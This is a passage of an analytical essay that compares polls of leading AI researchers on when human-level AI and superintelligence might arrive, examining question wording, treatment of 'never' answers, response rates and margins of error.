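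Etzioni didn't explain why he hadn't asked about danger, or defend treating 25 years as the limit of what people can foresee. He also didn't respond to Russell's complaint that Etzioni had misconstrued Russell's answer. He said only that the two sides differed on many details and that "time will tell". FHI called the response constructive, which fairly describes its tone, but it left the central objection unanswered.

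### What the poll does show

Setting aside the claim about danger, the poll does show that few of the eminent researchers it polled in early 2016 expected superintelligence soon. None of the 80 expected it within ten years, and only six expected it within 25. A claim that leading AI scientists thought superintelligence was imminent would have been wrong about this group. Newspaper readers may well have had that impression, so Etzioni did correct a mistake, even if Bostrom hadn't made it.

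It is harder to say whether the Fellows were more cautious than other researchers, because nobody asked ordinary conference authors the same question. Superintelligence is a much higher bar than HLMI in either sense, so we would expect any group to give later dates for it.

The most distinctive result is that a quarter of the Fellows answered "never". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, "never" made up at most 16.5% of the answers, even when the question was about a 90% chance of HLMI. Part of the gap must come from the Fellows being asked about superintelligence, which is a higher bar than HLMI. But a quarter is still a large minority to say "never" to one of their field's oldest ambitions.

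Russell was surprised when researchers said such things in public. In his 2019 article he discussed *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report by the AI100 group that described superhuman robots as probably impossible. To his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never publicly taken that view before, and he suspected they were acting out of tribalism, defending their field against what they saw as attacks. The Fellows answered anonymously, so they had less reason to defend the field's reputation. However, a question that began with Bostrom's name might have provoked some of the same defensiveness.

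The 20 Fellows may not all have meant the same thing by "never". Some may have believed that no machine could outthink the best people in practically every field. Others may have thought it possible in principle but too difficult for anyone to achieve, or expected people to decide against building such a machine. A Fellow who expected that decision might have done so because the danger seemed serious.

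## What have other polls of eminent researchers found?

Most of the other polls that writers cite for the views of leading AI researchers also included graduate students, ordinary conference authors or experts from other fields, and the organisers usually didn't publish the eminent researchers' answers separately. These polls are still useful because they go back to 1972 and some include questions that Etzioni didn't ask.

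### Michie's questionnaire of 1972

In June 1972 ten men from machine intelligence research and related industries met at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, to discuss the social effects of their work. Donald Michie, who directed Edinburgh University's machine intelligence department, organised the meeting. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) uses the meeting's archives to show that Michie gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He asked when machines would have roughly the intelligence of an adult human, on a scale from five to fifty years. He also asked whether human intellectual life would flourish or wither as a result, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over".

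Michie then put the same questionnaire to 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field, and published their answers in 1973. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* called it unclear whether he had run the poll himself, but Powell's archival work seems to show that he did. Michie didn't explain how he chose the 67 or give any criterion for eminence. The field was so small in 1972 that they probably included many of its leading figures, but the sample is at best partly elite.

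Michie's results have reached later readers in garbled form. The five percentages that Müller and Bostrom reprint from his graph add up to 62 rather than 100.

| Years until adult human level | Figure reprinted as a percentage | Share of answers, if the figures count people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 17 | 27% |
| 50 | 19 | 31% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% |

The figures are almost certainly numbers of people, not percentages. They add up to 62, and Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, says the poll had 63 respondents. A few of the 67 could easily have skipped the question. Grace also wrote that almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet turned out to be wrong by 2015. That fits if the figures are numbers of people, since 44 of 62 (71%) had answered 50 years or more. If the figures were percentages, only 44% would have given those answers.

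Grace thinks this poll counts against early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. The median answer was 50 years, compared with 30 to 40 in almost all the surveys taken between then and 2015. The poll offered only five answers, so someone who expected to wait 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Even so, these computer scientists don't look much more optimistic than their successors. Grace points out that MIRI's collection of dated AI predictions contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. The collection consists of public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than survey answers. The famous early promises may therefore have come from the people most willing to make them. This is a decent reason to poll a field rather than rely on its best-known members.

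About half of those who answered thought the risk of a takeover was negligible. Most of the others thought it was substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming", even though most people in the poll put human-level machines about 50 years away or further. Etzioni assumed that researchers who expect superintelligence late don't see it as a threat, but these answers, given 44 years earlier, suggest that many of them might.

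Powell argues that Michie filled the meeting at the villa largely with friends and colleagues from a tight circle of top universities. Selecting people by reputation often produces such a group. She also argues that the group preferred quantified forecasts to harder questions about responsibility. The villa's director, William Olson, thought the meeting badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

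### A vote at Dartmouth in 2006

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark half a century since the workshop that gave AI its name. All the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop came, along with many other prominent researchers and a few theorists. So did a group of graduate students with funding from DARPA, the American military's research agency. The organisers, James Moor and Carey Heckman, put multiple-choice questions to the room over three days, and people voted with wireless devices. The results went unpublished until Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed a selection. Two of the questions had the same five answers:

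| Earliest date | Machines can simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence (123 votes) | We understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought (110 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 11% |
| 11 to 25 years | 2% | 14% |
| 26 to 50 years | 11% | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 14% |

The left-hand column appears to show deep pessimism about the field among its founders and their heirs. In that column, 41% said "never", compared with 25% of AAAI Fellows who said it about superintelligence ten years later, even though superintelligence is a higher bar.

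But the question was odd. It echoed the proposal for the 1956 workshop, which conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Someone could think that a machine will always lack some feature of a human mind and still expect machines to do nearly all human work. The right-hand column suggests that many in the audience took "every aspect" literally. Fifty people ruled out simulating every aspect of human intelligence, but only 15 said we would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Thirteen fewer people voted on the brain question. Assuming nobody new joined the vote, at least 22 people must have said "never" to the first question and given a date for the second, even if all 13 who dropped out were among the fifty.

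We also can't separate the votes of the 1956 veterans from those of the students, because Müller and Bostrom report only combined totals. The vote is therefore poor evidence about eminent researchers in particular. The veterans were even more sceptical than the table suggests if the students were more hopeful than them, and less sceptical if the students were gloomier.

### Mixed samples from 2012 to 2023

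From about 2012, the economist Robin Hanson informally polled AI researchers he met who had about 20 years' experience in a subfield. He asked how far the subfield had come towards human-level ability in those 20 years, and they typically said 5% to 10%. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

Hanson's approach is appealing because a veteran knows the past of one subfield much better than the future of AI as a whole. However, he asked only a dozen or so people he happened to meet. He selected this elite sample by career length and didn't draw it from a list of researchers.

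In the broad survey of 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they started working in it, then projected the rest at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, while the same survey's direct question about HLMI gave 24 years, so extrapolating from past progress doesn't automatically produce very late dates. Hanson's estimates of centuries must be due more to whom he asked or when he asked them. I suspect the timing matters a lot, since he began before most of the successes of deep learning, but his sample is too small to separate the two.

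Walsh's early 2017 survey also had a robotics group that was partly elite. Walsh wrote to Fellows of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) who belonged to its robotics society, and to authors from a leading robotics conference, until he had at least 100 replies, and he ended up with 101.

| Chance of HLMI | Robotics group (101), median | AI authors (200), median |
|---|---|---|
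| 10% | 2033 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2065 | 2061 |
| 90% | 2118 | 2109 |

The two groups gave nearly the same dates. They also gave similar answers about jobs. On average, the robotics group thought that automation threatened 29 of 70 listed occupations, and the AI authors said 31, a difference that could easily be chance. Walsh didn't separate the IEEE Fellows from the conference authors, so the combined figures wouldn't show whether the Fellows were much more or much less cautious than the other roboticists. The dates for a 90% chance are also less reliable than they look. The latest options on the form were "2100", "after 2100" and "never", so a median of 2118 depends on how Walsh treated answers that named no year.

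Martin Ford, a writer on automation, chose his sample entirely by reputation. For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, he interviewed 23 leading figures in AI and asked them to name a year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of human-level AI. Eighteen did, most on condition that he not attach their names to their guesses. The average was 2099. Two went on the record, Ray Kurzweil with 2029 and Rodney Brooks with 2200. With only 18 answers, the average is sensitive to extreme ones. If Brooks had said 2100 instead, it would have fallen by more than five years. The TOP100's mean was likewise 22 years later than their median, so Ford's average shouldn't be compared with their median of 2050.

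In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 213 computer science professors. Professors are senior to most conference authors, but many of them don't work on AI, and a professorship doesn't mark eminence in the field the way a fellowship does. The firm also asked more about how to regulate AI than about when it would match people, so the poll can't be compared with the others on dates.

### A standing panel of prominent experts

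The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, which included 339 experts. The institute sought prominent people "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult", including highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, key technical staff at the frontier AI companies and influential policy specialists.

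LEAP is therefore an elite sample of experts on AI and its effects, and only partly an elite sample of AI researchers. Selecting people whom a policymaker would consult also favours those who are already visible in public debate. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, which may put off busy researchers who find forecasting pointless. But a survey of that length is harder to answer carelessly than the single question Etzioni asked the Fellows, and the experts also wrote out their reasons.

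The first rounds produced a picture of large but not explosive change:

- By 2030, AI would assist with 18% of working hours in the United States, up from about 4% in late 2024, and use 7% of the country's electricity.
- By 2030, AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.
- There was a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, or give substantial help in solving one.

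These are median forecasts, and the experts disagreed widely. On the Millennium problems, a quarter of them gave a probability above 81% and a quarter gave one below 30%. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the total spread in the forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts, with small differences that were rarely statistically significant. Prominent economists apparently reached the same conclusions as prominent computer scientists, which is weak evidence against the idea that technical distinction brings special insight into the future of AI. But the panel contains no ordinary AI researchers, so it can't be used to test whether prominent ones differ from them. It also has a second group of about 60 "superforecasters", people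 with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, who are described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. They mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

The median expert also expected much slower progress than the heads of the frontier AI companies, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Those executives are leading figures in AI by any ordinary standard, so a poll of them and a poll of LEAP's experts could both be described as polls of the top of the field, even though their forecasts would fall in very different decades.

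### The 23% that wasn't a probability

For LEAP, the Institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Soon after publication, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), pointed out that the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

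The share of panellists expected to choose a scenario can differ greatly from the scenario's probability. Suppose one expert is almost certain that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, and a colleague thinks this is only slightly more likely than not. Both should answer 30%, so readers can't tell from the answer how likely either of them thinks a slow future is. Similarly, a candidate whom a forecaster expects to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of victory. One of the report's authors at first defended the use of probabilities, but the Institute changed its text after further criticism. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the rapid scenario fits best.

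The post also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. No option describes progress stalling. The report's author replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. That is a fair defence of the option, but it also means that the experts disagreed about what AI could already do, as well as about its future.

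### The panel's date for AGI

In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

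A person who held both of those median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), and their 50% date would be later. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 2050 as the experts' 50% date.

This makes the panel look more cautious than the authors in the latest broad survey, who in December 2024 gave HLMI an even chance by 2042. The contrast is striking because HLMI includes physical tasks, which LEAP's definition mostly leaves out, and LEAP's question was asked more than a year later. But LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists, and the two organisers combined the answers differently, so I wouldn't take the gap as proof that eminent AI researchers expect a longer wait.

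In August and September 2025, interviewers asked 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities whether AI will automate AI research. Twenty named such automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about when it might happen. The interviewers chose people for their standing, and researchers who consider the subject silly had little reason to agree to an interview. The result is therefore good evidence that the concern is common among prominent researchers who will discuss it, but weaker evidence about those who won't.

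### Why a list of famous names is not a poll

In 2015 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, published a list of eminent AI researchers who took superintelligence seriously. Journalists had been claiming that no real expert did, and quoting the same few sceptics. Alexander counted as eminent only full professors at good universities who had highly cited papers, and very well-respected scientists in industry. His list included Stuart Russell, Richard Sutton, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

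He also required each person to have made several strong statements in favour of a near-term singularity or an extreme risk from superintelligent AI. Everyone on the list agreed because he left out everyone who didn't. That was fine for answering the journalists, but the list doesn't include the total number of people whose views he checked. Ten names could be half of 20 eminent researchers or half a percent of 2,000. A sceptic could draw up an equally impressive list of people who aren't worried, and both lists would be accurate.

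Open letters also give researchers no way to record disagreement. Grace and colleagues mention two widely signed letters on AI safety from 2023, one organised by the Future of Life Institute and the other by the Center for AI Safety. A researcher who didn't sign may disagree with the letter, but may also have disliked one phrase, avoided public campaigns on principle or never been invited. A paper with twenty or so eminent authors has the same limitation, because anyone who objected to its conclusions is unlikely to have put their name on it.

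A poll with a poor response rate is still better evidence than a letter of how common a view is. Etzioni invited 193 Fellows, and six of the 80 who replied expected superintelligence within 25 years. Depending on the views of the 113 who did not reply, between 3% and 62% of those invited shared that expectation. That range is very wide, but it has an upper limit, which nobody can calculate for a letter without knowing how many people its organisers approached.

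Signatures have an advantage over anonymous answers because readers can see who signed, check whether they are eminent, and give some weight to the fact that they risked their reputations. If a letter's organisers also published the names, or just the number, of people they invited, outsiders could at least work out what share had signed.

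## How much of the difference comes from the wording of the questions?

The Fellows look more sceptical than the TOP100, and the TOP100 gave an earlier date for HLMI than the first AI Impacts respondents did. But the three organisers each asked a different question, so we can't learn much about the respondents from either difference until we have compared the questions.

| | Fellows poll, 2016 | TOP100 survey, 2013 | AI Impacts surveys |
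|---|---|---|---|
| Event | An intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field | A machine that does most professions at least as well as a typical human | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Form of answer | One date band, with no probability | A year for each of three probabilities | Half the respondents: a wait in years for each of three probabilities. The other half: a probability for each of three set waits |
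| Width of bands | 10 years, 15 years, then no upper limit | Single years up to 5000 | No bands |
| "Never" | One of the four answers, and counted in the results | A box beside each probability, left out of the averages | No separate box. In 2023 a typed "never" became 100,000,000 years |

Müller and Bostrom's event is plainly the easiest to reach. The other two are harder to rank. Superintelligence requires much more ability than AI Impacts' HLMI, which machines reach as soon as they are slightly better than human workers. But HLMI also requires machines to be cheaper than people and to do every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house. A machine that couldn't do physical work, or that cost more to run than human workers, could be superintelligent by the Fellows' definition and still not count as HLMI. Most people would probably still date superintelligence later, but a researcher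 who thinks robotics is the slowest part of the field could date HLMI later without contradiction.

Müller and Bostrom also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, as did AI Impacts. Etzioni's question, as AI Impacts records it, did not include this condition. A Fellow who expected a war to end AI research therefore had good reason to answer "never" to his question.

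### A date that nobody could choose

Wide bands also affect Walsh's 2017 survey. It is the closest thing to a repeat of the TOP100 survey with ordinary conference authors, because Walsh copied the definition of HLMI and the three probabilities. But the TOP100 survey let respondents name any year, while Walsh offered 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and estimated each median by interpolating between the two nearest dates.

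Walsh's AI authors' median of 2061 for a 50% chance falls in the 25-year gap between two answer options, 2050 and 2075. Someone who had 2055 in mind had to tick one or the other, and the interpolation assumes that the people who ticked 2075 were spread evenly across the gap. If most of them were thinking of the 2050s, the true median was earlier than 2061. The medians of Walsh's authors and the TOP100 differ by eleven years, less than half the width of that gap.

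### What happened to the people who said "never"

Etzioni included "never" in his percentages, and 25% of respondents chose it. Müller and Bostrom reported it separately and calculated their averages from the remaining answers. If Etzioni had done the same, 60 Fellows would have remained, of whom 90% chose "more than 25 years" and 10% chose an earlier band.

We can also apply Etzioni's method to Müller and Bostrom's pooled answers by counting "never" as later than any date. This hardly matters at the 50% level. At the 90% level, the median moves from halfway through the dated answers to about 60% of the way through, so the pooled date would be later than 2075. The published tables don't show how much later.

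The AI Impacts surveys include people who answered "never". In the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with the highest year any other respondent had given. In 2023 they replaced it with 100,000,000 years, and found that the exact number made no difference to the results. A wait that long adds almost nothing to the average probability for this century, so each such person makes the aggregate date later. The same person would have had no effect on the TOP100's figures. This difference alone makes the conference authors look a little more cautious than the most-cited ones.

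### Putting the TOP100's answers into the Fellows' boxes

Müller and Bostrom asked the TOP100 about both HLMI and what would follow it, so we can estimate how someone with the group's typical views would have answered Etzioni's poll.

The Fellows' 25 years end in early 2041. The TOP100's medians give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. If the chance rises in a straight line between those years, it reaches about 36% in 2041.

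The TOP100 also gave a median chance of 50% that superintelligence would arrive within 30 years of HLMI. Half of 36% is 18%, but a person who held all these views would have to put the chance of superintelligence by 2041 lower than that, because the 50% applies to a full 30 years. If HLMI arrived in 2035, only six years would remain before the Fellows' deadline. Müller and Bostrom also report the TOP100's median chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI, which was 5%. If the chance climbs steadily from 5% after two years to 50% after 30, the chance of superintelligence by 2041 is only 7% or 8%.

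Someone who saw at least an 82% chance that superintelligence would *not* arrive within 25 years would be unlikely to tick either of the first two boxes. They would naturally choose "more than 25 years", as 54 of the 80 Fellows did. So the most popular answer in a poll meant to counter Müller and Bostrom's survey is the one we would expect from the typical views of that survey's most-cited respondents.

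The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The chance of HLMI rises in a straight line between 2024 and 2050. This matters little. A log-normal curve (one that rises quickly at first and then has a long tail) through the same two points gives 38% by 2041 instead of 36%.
- The speed of the second step doesn't depend on the date of the first. Someone might think that if HLMI comes early, superintelligence will follow quickly, and then 18% would be too low. But superintelligence can't come before HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's sense, so the figure could never exceed 36%.
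- One person held all the median views. In fact the medians come from different people, and the respondent in the middle on one question may have been far from the middle on another. Some of the 29 surely expected superintelligence by 2041. The organisers put the anonymised answers online, so somebody could redo the calculation for each respondent.
- The two surveys meant the same thing by superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, which is easier than doing so in practically every field. Correcting for this would lower the 18% further.

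The same calculation works for the other groups and for the broad 2016 survey, whose respondents gave a median chance of 50% that machines would be vastly better than people within 30 years of HLMI.

| Group | Chance of HLMI by 2041 | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Highest chance of superintelligence by 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP100 | 36% | 50% | 18% |
| Greek association | 38% | 55% | 21% |
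| PT-AI participants | 39% | 60% | 23% |
| AGI participants | 52% | 90% | 46% |
| All four groups | 51% | 75% | 38% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2016 | 28% | 50% | 14% |

Every figure in the last column is below 50%, even the AGI participants'. The allowance for timing that cut the TOP100's figure from 18% to 7% or 8% cuts the AGI group's from 46% to about 21%. So a person with the typical views of the AGI group, the most enthusiastic in the earlier survey, would have given Etzioni the same answer as a person with the typical views of the most-cited authors. Some AGI participants would have chosen an earlier band, but a 25-year cutoff could not distinguish between the typical views of these groups.

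Dafoe and Russell made a simpler version of this argument in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that more than half of Bostrom's respondents had given dates more than 25 years away for even a 50% chance of HLMI, let alone superintelligence. This is clearly true of the TOP100 but only just true of the pooled sample, whose median of 2040 was 27 years away in 2013. Counted from 2016, as the Fellows' 25 years were, 2040 is only 24 years away. According to FHI, the two also wrote a more detailed comparison and found the surveys' results similar.

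The conversion can't explain the 20 Fellows who said "never". The TOP100's medians imply a chance of at least 45% that superintelligence arrives by 2100, but Müller and Bostrom didn't ask what would happen if it hadn't arrived within 30 years of HLMI. Someone who shared all of the TOP100's median views could still answer "never" if they thought superintelligence would arrive within those 30 years or not at all, but would choose "more than 25 years" if they thought it could also arrive later.

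### Matching the Fellows to the 90% question

Walsh simply matched Etzioni's question to the one about a 90% chance of HLMI, which makes the two surveys' results look similar. He gave no argument for choosing 90%, but two are plausible. Etzioni's question asked when "we will achieve" something and didn't mention probabilities, so Fellows may have named a date by which they were nearly sure of it. The date by which HLMI is almost certain could also stand in for the date of a harder achievement.

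The share of respondents who answer "never" depends heavily on the probability attached to the question. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 1.2% of the 170 respondents answered "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI, 4.1% of the same group did so for a 50% chance, and 16.5% for a 90% chance. Etzioni's question attached no probability, and the 25% of Fellows who answered "never" is about six times the 4.1% figure but only about one and a half times the 16.5% figure.

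Walsh put little weight on the match and warned that the comparison supports few conclusions. If the polls are too different to show that the Fellows disagreed with the TOP100, they can't show agreement either, so his warning applies to both sides of the 2016 dispute.

### How far wording can move a forecast

The AI Impacts surveys directly measure the effect of wording, because their organisers randomly assigned respondents different wordings of the questions. The two groups should hold much the same views, so any large gap between their forecasts comes from the wording.

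One of these experiments varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave years for set probabilities of HLMI, and the others gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Logically, the two forms should produce the same forecast, because both describe points on the same probability curve. In 2023, the people who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, and the people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two.

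The second version gave later dates in 2016 and 2022 as well. After controlling for region, gender, citation count and seniority in the 2016 answers, Grace and colleagues found that people who gave years expected HLMI roughly 30% sooner than people who gave probabilities. The evidence for that effect was fairly weak (p = 0.044), but the effect appeared again in the larger surveys that followed. Nobody knows which version produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues average the two.

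Müller and Bostrom used only the version that tends to produce earlier dates. The first broad survey's date of 2061 comes partly from people who answered the other version, and it refers to a harder event than the TOP100's 2050. Both differences would make the conference authors look more cautious than the TOP100 even if the two groups agreed completely.

The other experiment changed the event being forecast. Most respondents gave a date for HLMI, which covers every *task*, but some gave one for full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, or at least close to it. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for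 occupations.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. Besides the change of noun, the occupations question lacked the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. It also came at the end of a series, after respondents had estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then did the same for an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases first may well have led them to give a later date for all occupations. Perhaps "task" also brings to mind something short and well defined, such as transcribing a recording. The gap therefore reflects more than the change of one word, but it shows how much the answers of similar groups of researchers can differ between two reasonable descriptions of human-level AI.

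The dates also depend on the method of summarising the answers. When Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 survey with Walsh's medians, they gave 2057 as their respondents' date, four years earlier than their aggregate forecast. The effect is bigger at low probabilities. The median 2016 respondent gave a 10% chance of full automation of labour within 50 years, while the averaged curve reached 10% after 20 years. A minority who expect something soon can raise the average to 10% long before the typical respondent's estimate reaches that level.

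### Ten years between groups, decades between questions

The TOP100's date for a 50% chance of HLMI was ten years later than the pooled date, and writers have used that gap to argue that the most eminent researchers are more cautious. The gap is much smaller than those AI Impacts produced by changing the question.

| Comparison | Earlier 50% date | Later 50% date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups and the TOP100, 2013 | 2040 | 2050 | 10 years |
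| Giving years and giving probabilities, 2023 | 2040 | 2057 | 17 years |
| All tasks and all occupations, 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| All tasks and all occupations, 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| All tasks and all occupations, 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Gaps in years can mislead when one survey's forecasts are further in the future than another's, but comparing ratios leads to much the same conclusion. In 2013 the TOP100 expected to wait 37 years, about 1.4 times as long as the 27 years the pooled sample expected. The form of the answer alone changed forecasts by a factor of about 1.4 in 2016 and 2 in 2023.

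These framing effects don't explain the gap between the TOP100 and the pooled sample, because Müller and Bostrom sent everyone the same questionnaire. That gap must come from who answered, or from chance. Wording does affect comparisons of the TOP100 with the Fellows, or of either group with conference authors. Even a twenty-year difference between two such polls isn't evidence that eminence affects a researcher's forecast, since changing the form of the answer can produce a difference that large.

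Surveys that keep their wording constant can still measure change. In 2023, even the more cautious half of the AI Impacts sample put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. The form of the answer therefore can't explain the 13-year shift towards earlier dates, although that shift was smaller than the 17-year gap between the two forms. Nobody has asked the Fellows Etzioni's question again or repeated the TOP100 survey, so neither group has a trend to compare with this one.

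Wording can also affect answers to questions about danger. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for unlikely events. AI researchers, who have more practice with numbers, gave more consistent answers. The 2023 survey used three versions of a question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance ranged only from 41% to 51%.

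The questions about danger are also the most similarly worded across the elite and broad surveys. AI Impacts uses the same five outcomes as Müller and Bostrom, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", though it gives human extinction as its example of the worst outcome where they wrote "existential catastrophe". The TOP100 gave that outcome an average probability of 8%, and the conference authors gave it 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. The definitions of HLMI differ and the surveys are about ten years apart, but the average for the most-cited authors in 2013 was only one percentage point below the average for the thousands of authors who answered in 2023.

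## How much can a few dozen answers show?

The TOP100 group gave later dates than the AGI participants, but only 29 of the 100 answered, and a different 29 might have given different dates. The Fellows poll has the same problem to a lesser degree, since 80 of 193 people answered.

Even if the people who answer a poll are a random sample of the group, they may by chance include too many sceptics, which would skew the result. This chance error shrinks as more people answer, but non-response bias may not. The margin of error that pollsters usually report covers only chance error.

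### The margin of error for the Fellows

Twenty of the 80 Fellows, or 25%, said "never". If the 80 were a random draw from the 193, the standard error of a share p among n answers would be √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.25 × 0.75/80), or 4.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of 9.5 points. If Etzioni repeated the draw many times and calculated a margin this way around each result, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share.

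That formula assumes a population much larger than the sample, but there are only 193 Fellows. If all of them had answered, there would be no chance error, yet the formula would still give a margin of 6 points. The finite population correction fixes this by multiplying the margin by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the size of the whole group. For the Fellows this is √(113/192), or 0.77, which reduces the margin from 9.5 points to 7.3. The share of all 193 who would say "never" is therefore probably between 18% and 32%, or roughly 34 to 62 people.

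The smaller margin applies only to claims about the 193 people invited. For claims about eminent AI researchers in general, even the uncorrected margin of 9.5 points would be too small, because the Fellows are not a random sample of that group.

The formula doesn't work for the first answer on Etzioni's form. According to AI Impacts, none of the 80 expected superintelligence within ten years, and a share of zero gives a margin of zero. A better method is to calculate how many Fellows with that view a random draw could have missed. If six of the 193 held it, the chance that 80 random picks would miss all six is about 4%. With five, it is about 7%. If the draw was random, we can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than five of the 193 expected superintelligence by 2026, which is a strong result for a poll of this size.

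### If the silent Fellows could think anything

The 80 Fellows who answered weren't a random sample, since Fellows chose whether to answer. The safest way to allow for this is to assume nothing about the 113 who didn't. The share of all 193 who would have said "never" is then somewhere between 10% (20/193), if none of the 113 would have said it, and 69% (133/193), if all of them would have.

The gap between these worst-case bounds equals the share of people who didn't reply, so it depends on the response rate and not on the number of answers.

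| Poll | Answers | Margin for a 50% share, if the answers were a random draw | Distance between the worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP100, 2013 | 29 of 100 | ±15 points | 71 points |
| AAAI Fellows, 2016 | 80 of 193 | ±8 points | 59 points |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 of 18,459 | ±2 points | 85 points |

The largest survey has by far the smallest chance error but the widest worst-case bounds. The elite polls do better than the broad survey only on these bounds, because a larger share of the people invited replied. The gap in response rates is even wider with a recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was even larger than the 2023 survey but had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts.

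Worst-case bounds are usually too pessimistic. It is implausible that all 113 Fellows who didn't respond would have said "never" when only a quarter of the respondents did. A more reasonable guess is that they would have said it at between half and twice the respondents' rate, which puts the share among all 193 Fellows between 18% and 40%. The upper end is still well above the 32% that chance error alone allows. For "never" to have been the majority view, 77 of the 113 (68%) would have had to hold it, which is hard to believe.

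Dafoe and Russell claim that more than half of the TOP100's respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That may well be true of the people who answered, but it doesn't establish what most of the hundred thought. If only 15 of the 29 respondents saw that much risk, the same calculations put the share among the whole hundred between 36% and 67% even if the respondents were a random draw, and between 15% and 86% in the worst case.

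### The margin of error for a median date

A median also has a confidence interval, and a pollster can find it by ranking the answers. The TOP100 group's median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050. If none of the 29 respondents ticked "never", that is the 15th date in order from earliest to latest, and the interval runs from the 9th date to the 21st.

The calculation is the same as for coin tosses. If the 29 were a random draw, each had an even chance of naming a date earlier than the true median of the whole group. The 9th date is later than the true median only if eight or fewer of the 29 dates fall before that median, and the chance of eight or fewer heads in 29 tosses is 1.2%. The 21st date is equally unlikely to be too early, so the interval between the two contains the true median 97.6% of the time. The interval from the 10th to the 20th date would contain it only 93.9% of the time,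 just short of the customary 95%. But 29 people are a large part of a group of 100, and adjusting for this raises the 93.9% to about 97%, so the narrower interval would be enough.

The dates are missing. Müller and Bostrom wrote that their website provided the raw data, but the results on the PT-AI site consist of medians, means and standard deviations. The address they gave for the data, PT-AI's *ai polls*, now holds little more than a reference to their paper. Unless the organisers still have the file, outsiders can't work out the interval, check Dafoe and Russell's 15% claim or recalculate anything from individual responses.

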